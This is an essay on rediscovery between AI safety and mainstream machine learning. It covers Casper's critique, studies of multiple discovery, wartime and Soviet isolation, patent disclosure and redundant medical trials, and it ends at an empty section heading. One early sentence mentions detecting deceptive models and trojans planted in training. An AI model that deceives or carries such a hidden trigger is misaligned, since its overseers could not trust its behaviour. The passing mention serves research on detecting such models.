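# Rediscovered Concepts in AI Safety and Machine Learning: Wasted Effort or Independent Confirmation?

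## The dispute, the two communities and what counts as a rediscovery

A rediscovery happens when someone independently arrives at an idea, method or result that other people already had. In artificial intelligence, two groups of researchers study the same computer programs, called neural networks, for different reasons and often in different places. One group works on AI safety, the prevention of serious harm from advanced AI. The other is the much larger field of machine learning, which builds programs that learn from data. AI safety researchers have several times rediscovered something that machine learning researchers already had under another name. Critics say this duplicates work and leaves the earlier researchers without credit. Defenders answer that independent discovery is a sign that an idea is right, and that researchers who worry about safety run different experiments even when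 they start from a familiar idea.

### The exchange of 2023

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, made the best-known statement of the criticism in a 2023 post on blind spots in AI safety research on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. He wrote that safety researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of work, and gave four examples. He said that others had studied superposition, in which several concepts share the same parts of a network, under the name entanglement. He likened reverse-engineering networks by hand to the automatic writing of programs. He considered detecting deceptive models almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. Finally, he placed a method for spotting dishonest answers in an existing family called contrastive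 probing.

Casper's explanation was largely social. A small number of institutions did most of the safety work on interpretability, and personal ties and a single web forum bound them together. He had often heard people advise junior researchers to start a project rather than spend much time on the literature, and had heard "traditional interpretability" used as a mildly disparaging name for everything outside. He also had a rough measure of how narrow the community's interests were. A survey of the field that he co-wrote in 2022 had 21 subsections of content; one dealt with circuits, the small groups of connected units that safety researchers liked to study, and only four drew in significant part on the safety community's work. (That count depends on how the survey's authors divided up the field, so it says little about the volume of work on either side.)

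Repetition was the harm he stressed most, but he also named lost inspiration, weaker relations with the rest of the field, and research that all depends on the same few approaches. The last point is somewhat awkward for him because a group that reads nobody else will at least avoid copying other people's mistakes, though its members may well copy each other's.

Some readers agreed and added examples from research on causality and on learning human values. One of them thought the forum's knowledge of causality had stopped at a textbook from 2008. Another reader downvoted the post, arguing that reinventing and reframing have value and that Casper had attacked a weak version of the case for them. Casper replied that productive reframing certainly exists but is not reliably good. He thought the new vocabulary for superposition had caused "generational confusion and insularity", and he asked what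 the best defence of isolation would be.

One commenter thought "reinventing" much too strong a word. Explaining a network might require program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do, but the commenter thought this far from obvious. The same commenter defended work on small artificial problems, saying it had often led scientists to theories that worked on real ones. Casper accepted that in general, but he argued that research on program synthesis had already shown how much harder the real problems are than the small ones, and that six years of work on circuits had produced no clear trend towards competitive tools. Even if he is right, nobody had repeated an experiment. The loss was that safety researchers had missed a neighbouring field's lesson about difficulty.

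The most careful reply distinguished two situations. Several groups in one field may study the same topic with different terms and habits of thought, which is normal. Or a group may use different terms because it has cut itself off, which may lead to confusion or waste. The commenter argued that much of Casper's evidence fitted either situation, and that a convincing case would have to identify a paper that presented an idea as new and an earlier paper that already contained it, or else a real instance of needless confusion. The commenter added that nobody can read everything, that outsiders see what researchers wrote and not how they came to think it, and that renaming ideas, or even starting from scratch, can help a field progress.

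Casper gave himself as an example of the confusion. He said he objected less to missing citations than to two influential papers having started a line of research that was needlessly separate from the older one. He also claimed that the disentanglement literature had produced valuable methods for building networks that are easier to interpret from the start, while the safety community had not. One person's confusion is weak evidence, but the claim about methods is more useful because others could check it.

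The charge has since come up again. *Methodological disaster zone*, an undated satirical poem on a Stanford University website, likens sparse autoencoders to K-SVD and ICA, two older techniques for splitting a signal into components. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that safety researchers use to split another network's internal state into simpler parts.

### The two communities

The AI safety community consists of researchers who want above all to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Many of them work at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind or at non-profits such as METR and FAR AI, and they often publish on their own forums and sites without peer review. Their motive affects what they look for. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Casper explained that a network can pass its standard tests and still behave dangerously on rare inputs that no tester thought to try, and that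 interpretability is one of the few approaches that might expose such behaviour. He welcomed the use of the same tools for legal accountability but did not consider it the most important one for safety. Others combine the two motives more freely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that better interpretability could help set bounds on a system's possible errors. In the same passage he mentions a reason that any university department could also give, which is that the law keeps opaque systems out of mortgage assessment because lenders must explain each decision.

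Mainstream machine learning is the research community based around universities, industry laboratories and peer-reviewed conferences. It includes natural language processing, which deals with text and speech. Conference referees can reject a paper that ignores earlier work. Forum posts do not go through this check before they appear, although readers may point out the earlier work afterwards, as Casper did. But mainstream researchers do not all read the same work either. Casper lists older terms for ideas close to superposition, including "distributed coding" (1989), "entanglement" (2012) and "semantic bottlenecking" (2019), all from outside the safety community. Renaming is therefore not unique to AI safety. To show that safety researchers do it unusually often, a critic would need to compare them with researchers in other neighbouring fields.

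Many people, including Casper, belong to both communities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which covers research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations, has authors from Anthropic, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind as well as Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University. They include Casper and Atticus Geiger. One of the 2023 commenters thought safety researchers had neglected Geiger's work on causal explanation when they developed a similar technique, causal scrubbing. Also in 2025, Anthropic and another company, Goodfire, organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the next five years of interpretability. Christopher Potts's discussion paper for that meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), described responses to the whole field that ranged from scepticism to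 dismissal, so the attendees evidently had critics in common. Joint papers and meetings are evidence of contact, but they don't show how much each community reads of the other's older work.

### What the researchers are looking at

Most of the disputed cases concern the inside of a neural network, which is a long calculation on numbers. The input, whether a photograph or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. In the simplest kind of layer, a unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum:

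a_i = f(Σ_j w_ij x_j + b_i)

The x_j are the incoming numbers, the w_ij are the weights of unit i, b_i is the constant, and f might, for instance, replace every negative sum with zero. The result, a_i, is the unit's activation for that input. The weights are set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. Training adjusts them in small steps to improve the network's outputs on a large set of examples, so even the people who built a network may not know how it does what it does.

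A layer's activations form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French. Sometimes a feature corresponds to a single unit, but often it corresponds to a direction in this space. For example, if a layer has two units with activations 3 and 1, and the direction for French is (0.6, 0.8), then the strength of the feature is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and both units contribute to it.

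Researchers can look for such a direction by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. A successful probe does not establish what the network represents. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains, a probe may be biased towards the contexts in which its makers tested it, and a network might have several concepts of a cat, such as the animal in biology, the pet and the metaphor, each in a different direction. Two groups could each report finding "the" feature for cats but have found different things.

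### Four grades of overlap

Sharing a term does not make one piece of work a rediscovery of another. In machine translation, for example, "alignment" means matching the words of a sentence with the words of its translation, while in AI safety it means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

The two communities may work on the same question using different frameworks. A commenter on Casper's post compared finite factored sets, a mathematical framework for causality from the safety community, with academic research on causal representation learning, which studies how to reason about cause and effect when the variables are not fixed in advance. Another reader took this to mean that academics had already done the work, and asked where. The commenter answered that the two frameworks were distinct and shared only a motivating question. The remaining worry was that people who do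 not know what hundreds of others have tried on a question are unlikely to add something new to it.

Two groups may use the same method, meaning essentially the same operation, even if the details differ. In 2022 safety researchers introduced the softmax linear unit to make individual units easier to interpret. It multiplies each number x_i in a layer by exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j), so the largest values suppress the others. Ten years earlier AlexNet, a network that classifies images, divided each activation by a quantity that grows with the squares of its neighbours' activations. Both are forms of what Casper calls lateral inhibition, in which active units damp the units around them. But the two groups were working on different questions, since AlexNet's designers wanted to reduce classification errors rather than make units easier to interpret.

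The two communities may also reach the same result, meaning the same claim about the world, whatever methods they used. Casper's closest example is Thorpe's 1989 work on how a code can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is also the central idea of superposition. Even this may not be the same result, because an argument that such a code is possible differs from evidence that a trained network uses one.

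Much of the 2023 quarrel comes from people using evidence of a weaker overlap to support claims of a stronger one. Program synthesis and reverse-engineering networks share at most a question, but "reinvented" suggests a shared method or result. One commenter observed that people publish on the same topic as somebody else all the time, but that doing exactly the same technical thing is much rarer than researchers tend to think.

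### Timing, and what each side would have to show

How the second group came to the idea matters as much as the degree of overlap. In a simultaneous discovery, two groups reach the idea at about the same time, and neither could have read the other's account. In a late rediscovery, the earlier work had been in print for years, and a search might have found it. Knowing reuse under a new name is neither, because the second group got the idea from the first. Casper's leading example may be partly a case of knowing reuse. He wrote that the researchers who popularised "superposition" in 2020 seemed to know the literature on entanglement, and that a later paper, in 2022, discussed related work far more fully. If they took the idea from that literature, their agreement with it confirms nothing. The new name could still harm later students, who might search for one term and miss the work that uses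 the other.

Critics claim that rediscovery in AI safety has been wasteful. Waste here means repeated work that added nothing and that researchers would not have done had they known the earlier work. Both conditions can fail. A group may have known the earlier papers and repeated an experiment to check it. The repetition may also have corrected an error or extended a finding to a kind of network that the earlier authors could not have studied. If a safety motive led researchers to test something new, as the defenders' remark about different experiments suggests, that part of their work was not repetition. Lost credit is a separate harm. An uncited author has a grievance even when the later work was excellent, and a generous list of references does not recover the months spent on an experiment from which nobody learned anything.

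Defenders claim that rediscovery confirms an idea, meaning that it raises the probability that the idea is sound. This holds only if a sound idea was more likely to be rediscovered than an unsound one. Two groups that took the same false assumption from the same textbook would agree just as readily as two groups that were right. The claim therefore depends on independence, the degree to which the two discoveries do not share sources, methods, assumptions or errors. A common source would count against the claim in a particular case, and evidence that ideas found twice fail as often as ideas found once would count against it in general.

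A single piece of work can't be both wasted effort and independent confirmation, since a rediscovery that raises confidence in a finding has added something. It can be neither, since a group might knowingly repeat an old experiment on the same flawed data, which wastes nothing in the defined sense but also confirms nothing. A single paper can contain some of each, for instance when researchers spend months rebuilding a method that was already available and then run a new test that strengthens an old finding.

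## How often discoveries are made more than once

If most important ideas have several independent discoverers, a few rediscoveries by AI safety researchers don't suggest unusual ignorance. Sociologists have collected cases of multiple discovery for about a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150. Famous examples include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed separately, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers at almost the same time.

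### Merton's thesis

The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called independent discoveries of the same thing "multiples" and wrote that the history of science contains thousands of them, some simultaneous and some years apart. He took them as a sign that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem.

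In a 1961 paper, Robert Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries made independently by more than one person, even when only one discoverer is known. Part of his evidence came from researchers who found that someone else had published first. A scientist who abandons a project after reading a rival's paper leaves no published record of the work, so a discovery that seems to have had one author may just be the version that came out first. This is a fair point about the records, but it also makes the thesis hard to refute, because a defender can always suppose an unrecorded rival.

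Merton saw some use in the repetition, since a finding with several discoverers is less likely to be overlooked. Repetition also protects science against accidents. Clancy writes in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research, that if the thesis is right, somebody else would have come up with relativity had Einstein died in childhood.

The idea of multiple independent discovery was itself discovered independently several times. Merton named more than a dozen people who had noticed the phenomenon, among them Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, and he traced parts of the explanation to Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier. He thought it appropriate that the hypothesis should be confirmed by its own history, but he also complained that the idea had stood still all that time, as though "condemned to repetition without extension". So the history he offered as confirmation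 also includes much that the critics of AI safety would call waste.

He argued that scientists who have never met make the same discovery because much the same social and intellectual forces act on all of them. If so, their discoveries are not fully independent, which makes it harder to treat a multiple as confirmation. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) restates the thesis and points out that the network designs that dominated the 2010s came from several laboratories at nearly the same time, after a long dormant period. But those laboratories could all buy the same faster processors and had read many of the same papers.

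### Chance and the Poisson model

A list of multiples cannot show how often discoveries are made more than once, because it leaves out comparable discoveries that had only one discoverer. Merton listed 264 multiples. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later gathered 1,434 over a decade of searching by hand. Longer lists have the same problem, and famous discoveries are more likely to be included than obscure ones.

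Simonton and the historian of science Derek de Solla Price approached the problem by treating discovery as partly a matter of chance. Suppose that many researchers could make a certain discovery, that each has a small probability of doing so, and that nobody's success affects anybody else's. The number of people who make it then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events:

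P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

P(k) is the probability that exactly k people make the discovery, and μ is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery. For example, if 1,000 researchers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of making a given discovery, μ = 1. The formula gives a 37% chance that nobody makes the discovery, 37% that one person does, 18% that two do and 8% that three or more do. About 42% of the discoveries that were made would be multiples.

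If the model were right, one could also use it to estimate the missing denominator. The formula implies that P(3) / P(2) = μ / 3, so a list with 100 discoveries made by two people and 33 made by three gives a μ of about 1. One could then infer from this list alone that about 200 discoveries had been made by one person and that another 200 had not been made at all.

This works only if every possible discovery has the same μ, and the data don't support that. Li and colleagues compared four collections: Merton's, Simonton's, 880 cases from a database of protein structures, and 624 that they had identified from citations. All four had a long tail, meaning that some discoveries had many more discoverers than a Poisson distribution would allow. Differences in how attractive or difficult ideas are would produce such a tail. Suppose that nine ideas in ten have a μ of 0.5 and the tenth has a μ of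 5.5. The average is still 1, but about 6.4% of the ideas have five or more discoverers, compared with 0.4% when μ is 1 for all of them.

The model also assumes that researchers keep working on a problem after someone else has solved it. In practice, most stop when they learn of the solution.

### Attempts to measure a rate

Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey included the scooped researchers whom the lists leave out. He asked 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether others had anticipated their work. According to Clancy, 63% said this had happened at least once, and 16% said more than once. A more useful figure is that 1.2% said somebody had already anticipated their current project. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%.

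The answers are only loosely consistent with each other. If the chance of such a disappointment were 2.5% for each project, a scientist would need about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of at least one. Perhaps some respondents counted partial overlaps when they looked back over their careers.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better records. Structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, normally deposit a finished model in the Protein Data Bank before they publish. The deposit usually stays confidential until the paper appears, so the database shows when two teams were working on closely related proteins at the same time. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9% of proteins. In the Poisson model, that share corresponds to a μ of about 0.06 rather than 1.

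Coming second hurt these teams less than scientists tend to believe. Most of them published anyway, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations than the winners' papers. The penalty was larger when more time passed between the two publications. Clancy suspects that other scientists are much less forgiving when someone begins a project after the earlier work is public, as usually happens in a late rediscovery.

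Repeated discoveries can also be counted by tracking new vocabulary. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) collected 6,456 papers by people interested in evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to health and disease. They looked for technical words that first appeared in these papers between 2007 and 2011 and then recurred every year. Five words first appeared in more than one paper in the same year: "metabolites", "chromatin", "triglyceride", "epigenome" and "exome". These words came from 22 papers, which the team reduced to 19 independent events by checking for shared authors and for citations between the papers.

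Several papers introducing the same new word is weak evidence that they made the same discovery. The five papers that introduced "triglyceride" included one on the development of rats' lungs and another on metabolic illness in Samoa. Painter and colleagues define the innovation as a concept's arrival in the field rather than its invention, but even on that definition, the concept may have served unrelated purposes in the five papers.

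Using a looser criterion, Clancy also reports that of 3,488 new words that reappeared in at least one later year, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. He thinks this is too high because it includes authors who used the same new word in several of their own papers. He considers 2 to 3% plausible, but this is a guess.

Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cited together inside the same parentheses. He found 10,927 pairs. The papers in a pair tended to have similar wording and to have appeared close together in time, often one after the other in the same issue of a journal. Fewer than one in a thousand of PubMed's 29.3 million papers belongs to such a pair, but this rate is unreliable because each paper needed at least five citations, and Bikard needed the full text of at least three papers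 that cited both. If only one paper in a hundred could have met these conditions, the true share would be a few per cent.

The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013 American law favoured the first person to invent something over the first to apply, so the patent office sometimes had to decide between rivals. It issued 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014. Clancy divides that number by about 6.3 million successful applications to get 0.02%.

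### Finding twins in citation networks

Citation data cover far more papers than a survey or a single database can, but they make independence harder to establish. Li and colleagues began with the disruption index:

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

Here N_i is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, N_j is the number that cite both, and N_k is the number that cite only the references. D approaches 1 when later authors cite the new paper but not the work it built on. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had a D above 0.2 and at least 100 citations, and grouped those with the same most-cited reference. They reasoned that two papers that displaced the same predecessor had probably served the same purpose.

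They tested part of this reasoning by checking whether highly disruptive papers shared a field with their most-cited reference. The probability was 0.62, compared with 0.015 for papers paired at random. But the scheme had only 292 fields, so two papers in the same field, such as molecular biology, can be about different things. A shared reference also doesn't show that the second group worked without knowledge of the first. One of their examples is the double helix, which they credit both to Watson and Crick and, independently, to Franklin and Gosling. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished data, so the two papers were not independent in this sense.

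The index also works poorly for twins that cite each other, as Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) showed in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. In November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting each announced the discovery of the J/ψ meson, and each cited the other's paper. Later papers that cited both therefore counted in N_j, which gave the two papers D values of −0.11 and −0.64. Without the mutual citations, the values would have been 0.085 and 0.80. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on how particles acquire mass has a D of −0.27 because it cites the independent paper by François Englert and Robert Brout, which has a D of 0.15. None of the four papers would pass a threshold of 0.2, so Li and colleagues' method is likely to miss some of the clearest simultaneous discoveries.

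Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative in which a program gives each paper two sets of coordinates, one for the work the paper draws on and one for the later work that draws on it. If two papers are close together in the second set, later scientists have used them in similar ways. The team applied this method to physics papers from the American Physical Society and picked out the closest pairs from the same year, which gave 18,417 candidates.

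Kim and colleagues then checked 80 papers by hand, all with more than 300 citations. They classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of these cases the same authors had spread their findings over several publications. Only the other 34, or 42.5% of the 80 papers, acknowledged an independent counterpart. These figures count individual papers, not pairs. The result measures how often the program's suggestions are right for very highly cited papers, not the share of discoveries that people make twice. In Physics World's *Have you published a disruptive paper?*, which covered the later publication in *Science Advances*, Kojaku suggests using the measure to set funding priorities, but anyone using it to find independent discoveries would still have to read the papers.

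Even a published acknowledgement of independent discovery is weaker evidence of independence than it used to be. Scientific American reports that two groups studying unclonable encryption, a specialised topic in quantum cryptography, separately reached the same result by asking the same AI model the same question. A check for shared authors would count the two results as independent, but an error in the model could have misled both groups.

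### Why the rates differ

The studies counted different things. Hagstrom's respondents could report a project that never reached print, whereas Bikard could count only published papers that had been cited. A patent dispute requires two legal claims that cover substantively the same invention, which is a much stricter requirement than a new keyword. The field also matters. Structural biologists can see which proteins nobody has solved, so two teams can easily pick the same one, and it is fairly clear afterwards whether they did. Researchers trying to explain a neural network have no such list of targets.

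Promising ideas also attract more people. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations the structure of each protein would bring, using only facts that scientists could have known before they started, such as whether humans have the protein. More teams worked on the proteins with higher estimates, and the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. These estimates are better evidence than later citation counts, because two papers on one protein may draw attention to each other. Proteins with several discoverers did also receive more citations, an average of 26 in five years compared with 17 for the rest. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists were more likely to have had someone else publish their findings first, even after he allowed for how much they had published.

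Merton's thesis is therefore more accurate for important discoveries than for discoveries in general. The exceptions are ideas whose importance becomes clear only later. Few people look for these, and if the one person working on such an idea gives up, decades may pass before anyone else finds it.

### Rediscovery over twenty years

Clancy used the rates to estimate roughly how long an idea would stay unfound if its discoverer had dropped it. If somebody else finds it with a constant probability p each year, the chance that it remains unfound after 20 years is (1 − p)^20. This is 67% if p is 2% and 54% if p is 3%, so an ordinary idea would more likely than not remain unfound. If the 2 to 3% risk covers a two-year project rather than a single year, the chance rises to between 74% and 82%. For an important idea, Clancy supposes a yearly probability of 10%, which lowers the chance to 12%.

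The 10% figure is an assumption. The value of p may also change over time, since progress in a field could make an idea easier to discover or lead everyone away from it.

The higher figure is probably the better guide for a concept that two neighbouring communities both consider important. If mainstream machine learning had 50 concepts that the AI safety community needed but had not read about, safety researchers would rediscover about 20 of them within five years at a rate of 10% a year. Casper's four examples would then be unremarkable. They might be alarming if only five such concepts existed, but nobody has counted how many there are, and his examples have the same defect as Ogburn and Thomas's list.

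A high rate of rediscovery does not make the rediscovered ideas more likely to be true, because a mistaken idea can also seem promising to two communities at once. It also does little to excuse overlooking published work. Hill and Stein's rival teams could not have read each other's results, which were still confidential, and war and the Cold War kept other scientists apart for years. A safety researcher in 2020 faced no such barrier to reading a machine learning paper from 2012. Patents offer some evidence that duplication continues even when people can look up earlier work. When the American patent office began to disclose applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it had granted them, later applications that conflicted with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15%. Some of the remaining applicants may have known of the earlier invention and tried to work around it, but others had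 probably not searched well enough to find it.

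## What happened when researchers were cut off from earlier work

War and politics have sometimes stopped scientists from reading each other's work for years. Economists treat these interruptions as natural experiments, which are events that researchers don't control but that change one group's circumstances much as an experimenter would. Economists can use them to check whether isolated researchers mostly repeat each other's work or go in different directions.

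### The First World War

In 1914 scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with those in the Central countries, mainly Germany and Austria-Hungary. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the break partly from the stamps Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. A German chemistry journal that took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war took about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but seven from 1915 to 1918. Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

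The economists examined 35,126 papers from 1905 to 1930 and sorted their references to recent research into work from the author's own country, from other countries on the same side, and from the enemy. After 1914 the enemy share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which they describe as a decline of about 85%. That figure combines the fall in enemy citations with the rise in home citations, so it can exceed 100%, as it does for the most-cited 1% of research (131%). Because the three shares add up to roughly one, the estimates imply that the enemy share about halved, from 26% to 13% of references, while the home share rose from about 60% to 70%.

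Most of the missing references were probably to papers that scientists did not know about. A French chemist might have read a German paper and refused to cite it out of hostility, so Iaria and colleagues looked at citations to prewar research, which had already reached both sides. Hostile scientists would presumably have stopped citing that research too, but citations to it did not fall.

To find out whether the two sides also began to study different things, the team compared the titles of their papers using latent semantic analysis, which treats words as related if they tend to appear in similar contexts. They started with a table that had a row for each of 79,438 titles, all in English translation, and a column for each of 35,119 word stems. Words that occur in many titles, such as "study", received less weight. The method then compresses the columns into a smaller number of components,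 so that a title containing "manifold" can resemble one containing "topology" even if they have no words in common. If δ_ic is the score of title i on component c, the similarity between titles i and j is

sim(i, j) = Σ_c δ_ic δ_jc / (√(Σ_c δ_ic²) × √(Σ_c δ_jc²))

This is 1 for identical titles and 0 for completely different ones.

For each paper, the team found the most similar recent title from its own country, from its allies and from the enemy. After 1914, similarity to enemy papers fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to papers from home. It began to recover in the 1920s but did not return to its pre-war level until 1930. Papers from neutral countries showed no such change. Military research does not seem to explain the fall, because leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in weapons, made little difference.

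On average, papers on one side no longer had a close counterpart on the other, so scientists had not mainly gone on making the same discoveries without knowing it. A minority of papers may still have been exact repetitions, which the team did not count.

Different words for the same topic could also look like a difference in topic. This matters for any comparison with AI, where people often complain that old ideas have been renamed. Iaria and colleagues think this is an unlikely explanation of their result, because all the titles had been translated into English and their method would link two terms if both sides later settled on one of them. Their reasoning is weaker for terms the two sides never reconciled.

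Before the war, American biochemists had relied on German research much more than American biologists had, and the estimates imply that the separation reduced their output by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the other side's best work also produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms. Isolation made scientists' work less similar to the enemy's, but these results give no sign that it made the work more original.

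### Soviet and American mathematics

Soviet and American mathematicians were cut off from each other for much longer. Between 1922 and 1992 the Soviet government restricted, with varying severity, whom its scientists could write to, where they could travel and where they could publish. In a political campaign in 1936, the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin was accused of saving his main results for foreign journals. Afterward, his colleagues published almost exclusively in Soviet journals and in Russian.

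Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted papers by field for the last years of this separation. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 in statistics. These differences arose partly from where particular mathematicians happened to work. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov built up a school in probability that attracted the young Vladimir Arnold, and the United States had no equivalent. John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard built similar schools in the topology of manifolds (curved spaces of any dimension), and the Soviet Union never produced comparable work. Money and politics also had an effect. Soviet mathematicians had less computing equipment, and one American who had known some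 of them since the 1960s thought they avoided statistics because handling sensitive data was dangerous.

When contact resumed, some Americans found that Soviet scientists had answers they had long been looking for. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. This is better evidence of what isolation can yield than the counts of papers, since a country can publish heavily in a field without finding anything that others need. But it is only one example, and a newspaper chose it because it was striking.

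The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled after 1990. Citations to old Soviet papers also rose, to about 40% above their earlier trend. English translations of Soviet journals had often been available since 1949, so Americans had evidently left much of this work unread.

Borjas and Doran quote one case in which being cut off from earlier work led to a rediscovery. In January 1962 NASA announced that its satellite Explorer XII had found a radiation belt with an "unexpected boundary" 40,000 miles from the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and translated Soviet journals had reported it in English in 1960 and 1961. The second measurement may have been a useful check, but NASA could not have planned it as one without knowing about the first.

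It is less clear how much mathematics as a whole gained from the renewed contact. Of the 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, 336 went to the United States, and the Americans whose research overlapped most with theirs became less productive. Some moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total. Because universities had a limited number of posts, the ideas could have improved even though the number of papers stayed about the same.

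### Earlier disclosure of patent applications

In November 2000, the American patent office began disclosing inventions earlier. This was a smaller experiment in the opposite direction, because it let inventors read about each other's work sooner. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, counted how often examiners cited a given patent when rejecting a later claim as obvious or not new.

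They mainly compared patents filed in the month before the change with patents filed in the month after it. American examiners used the later group to block roughly 10 to 13% fewer claims. The team also compared American patents with European applications for the same inventions, and patents that the new rule strongly affected with others that foreign offices were already publishing early. The three comparisons gave estimated reductions in duplicated claims of 2.9% to 14.3%, a somewhat wider range than the 5 to 15% in Clancy's summary. Inventors could opt out of early publication, and patents whose owners did so showed no significant change, as one would expect if publication was responsible.

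The team measured the benefit of reading about an invention somewhat sooner. The reform brought publication forward by about two years rather than making permanent secrets public, and new applications still stayed secret for 18 months. The result therefore does not mean that over 85% of duplication would remain no matter what inventors could read.

A blocked claim is also only a rough sign of duplicated research. Some of the improvement may have come from lawyers who read the new documents and wrote narrower claims for work their clients had already done. Lück and colleagues found fewer abandoned applications, which suggests that the effect went beyond wording, but spending on research did not fall. They estimate that even if none of the research changed, the reduction in paperwork would save millions of hours of professional work over nine years.

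Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, studied the same reform and found that it reduced overlap between similar patents but increased overlap between distant but related ones. Inventors apparently used the disclosures to keep away from close rivals and to borrow from people in other areas.

This helps explain how separation can produce both duplication and divergence. Teams working on nearly the same problem are more likely to duplicate each other's work if they can't see each other's results. Teams working on less similar problems lose the chance to take up each other's ideas, so their work has less in common. The effect on originality is less clear. Hegde and colleagues found that earlier publication led to more patents but lowered the average inventive step and originality of new ones. The average could have fallen because inventors filed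 additional minor patents, without any loss of major inventions, so the finding is not clear evidence in favour of isolation.

### Repeated trials in medicine

Researchers can measure the consequences of overlooking earlier work more directly in clinical medicine, because many trials address the same question and have numerical results. In a cumulative meta-analysis, a researcher combines the trials in order of publication and recalculates the overall result after each one. The point at which the result becomes precise and stops changing shows roughly when the question had been answered.

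Fergusson, Glass and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Aprotinin in Cardiac Surgery*, applied this method to a drug that reduces bleeding. They found 64 trials from 1987 to 2002. By the twelfth, published in June 1992, the combined result had settled at an odds ratio of 0.25, meaning that the drug cut the odds of needing a transfusion to a quarter. Researchers then published 52 more trials. The typical report cited 20% of the earlier trials, and 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest one, which had 1,784 patients. Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, an account of the case for the general public, also blames the funders, universities, ethics committees and journals that let the unnecessary research go ahead.

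Calling all 52 trials wasted would be too harsh, because showing that aprotinin works better than nothing does not show whether it is safer than the alternatives. As Hébert, Fergusson and colleagues recount, a later trial compared it with two other drugs that also reduce bleeding. The organisers stopped the trial early after an interim analysis showed deaths rising from 4% to 6%, and the manufacturer's product left the world market in October 2007. The finding remains disputed, and *Putting the record straight on aprotinin as safe and effective* (2013), a meta-analysis that includes this trial, defends the drug. Even so, a researcher who declined to run another aprotinin trial because the first dozen had shown that it worked would have missed the more important question of its safety. The trials that are hard to defend only retested whether the drug reduced transfusions, and gave some patients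 no effective treatment to do so.

Aprotinin was one case among many. *A Systematic Examination of the Citation of Prior Research in Reports of Randomized, Controlled Trials* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) used 227 meta-analyses to identify the earlier trials that each of 1,523 trial reports could have cited. The median report cited 21% of them, and the median number cited was two, however many were available. Of the reports that had at least five predecessors, nearly half cited one or none. Researchers may have read trials they didn't cite, or relied on a review, so these figures probably overstate their ignorance of earlier work. But researchers are supposed to explain in their report why the trial was needed, and two references are seldom enough for that when there are twenty earlier trials.

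More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists and can do serious harm. *Effect of Redundant Clinical Trials from Mainland China Evaluating Statins in Patients with Coronary Artery Disease* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2021) identified 2,045 trials that were still recruiting patients after guidelines strongly recommended statins. It estimated that patients in the control groups, who did not receive the drugs, suffered 3,470 extra major cardiac events as a result, including 559 deaths.

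### How far the comparison with AI holds

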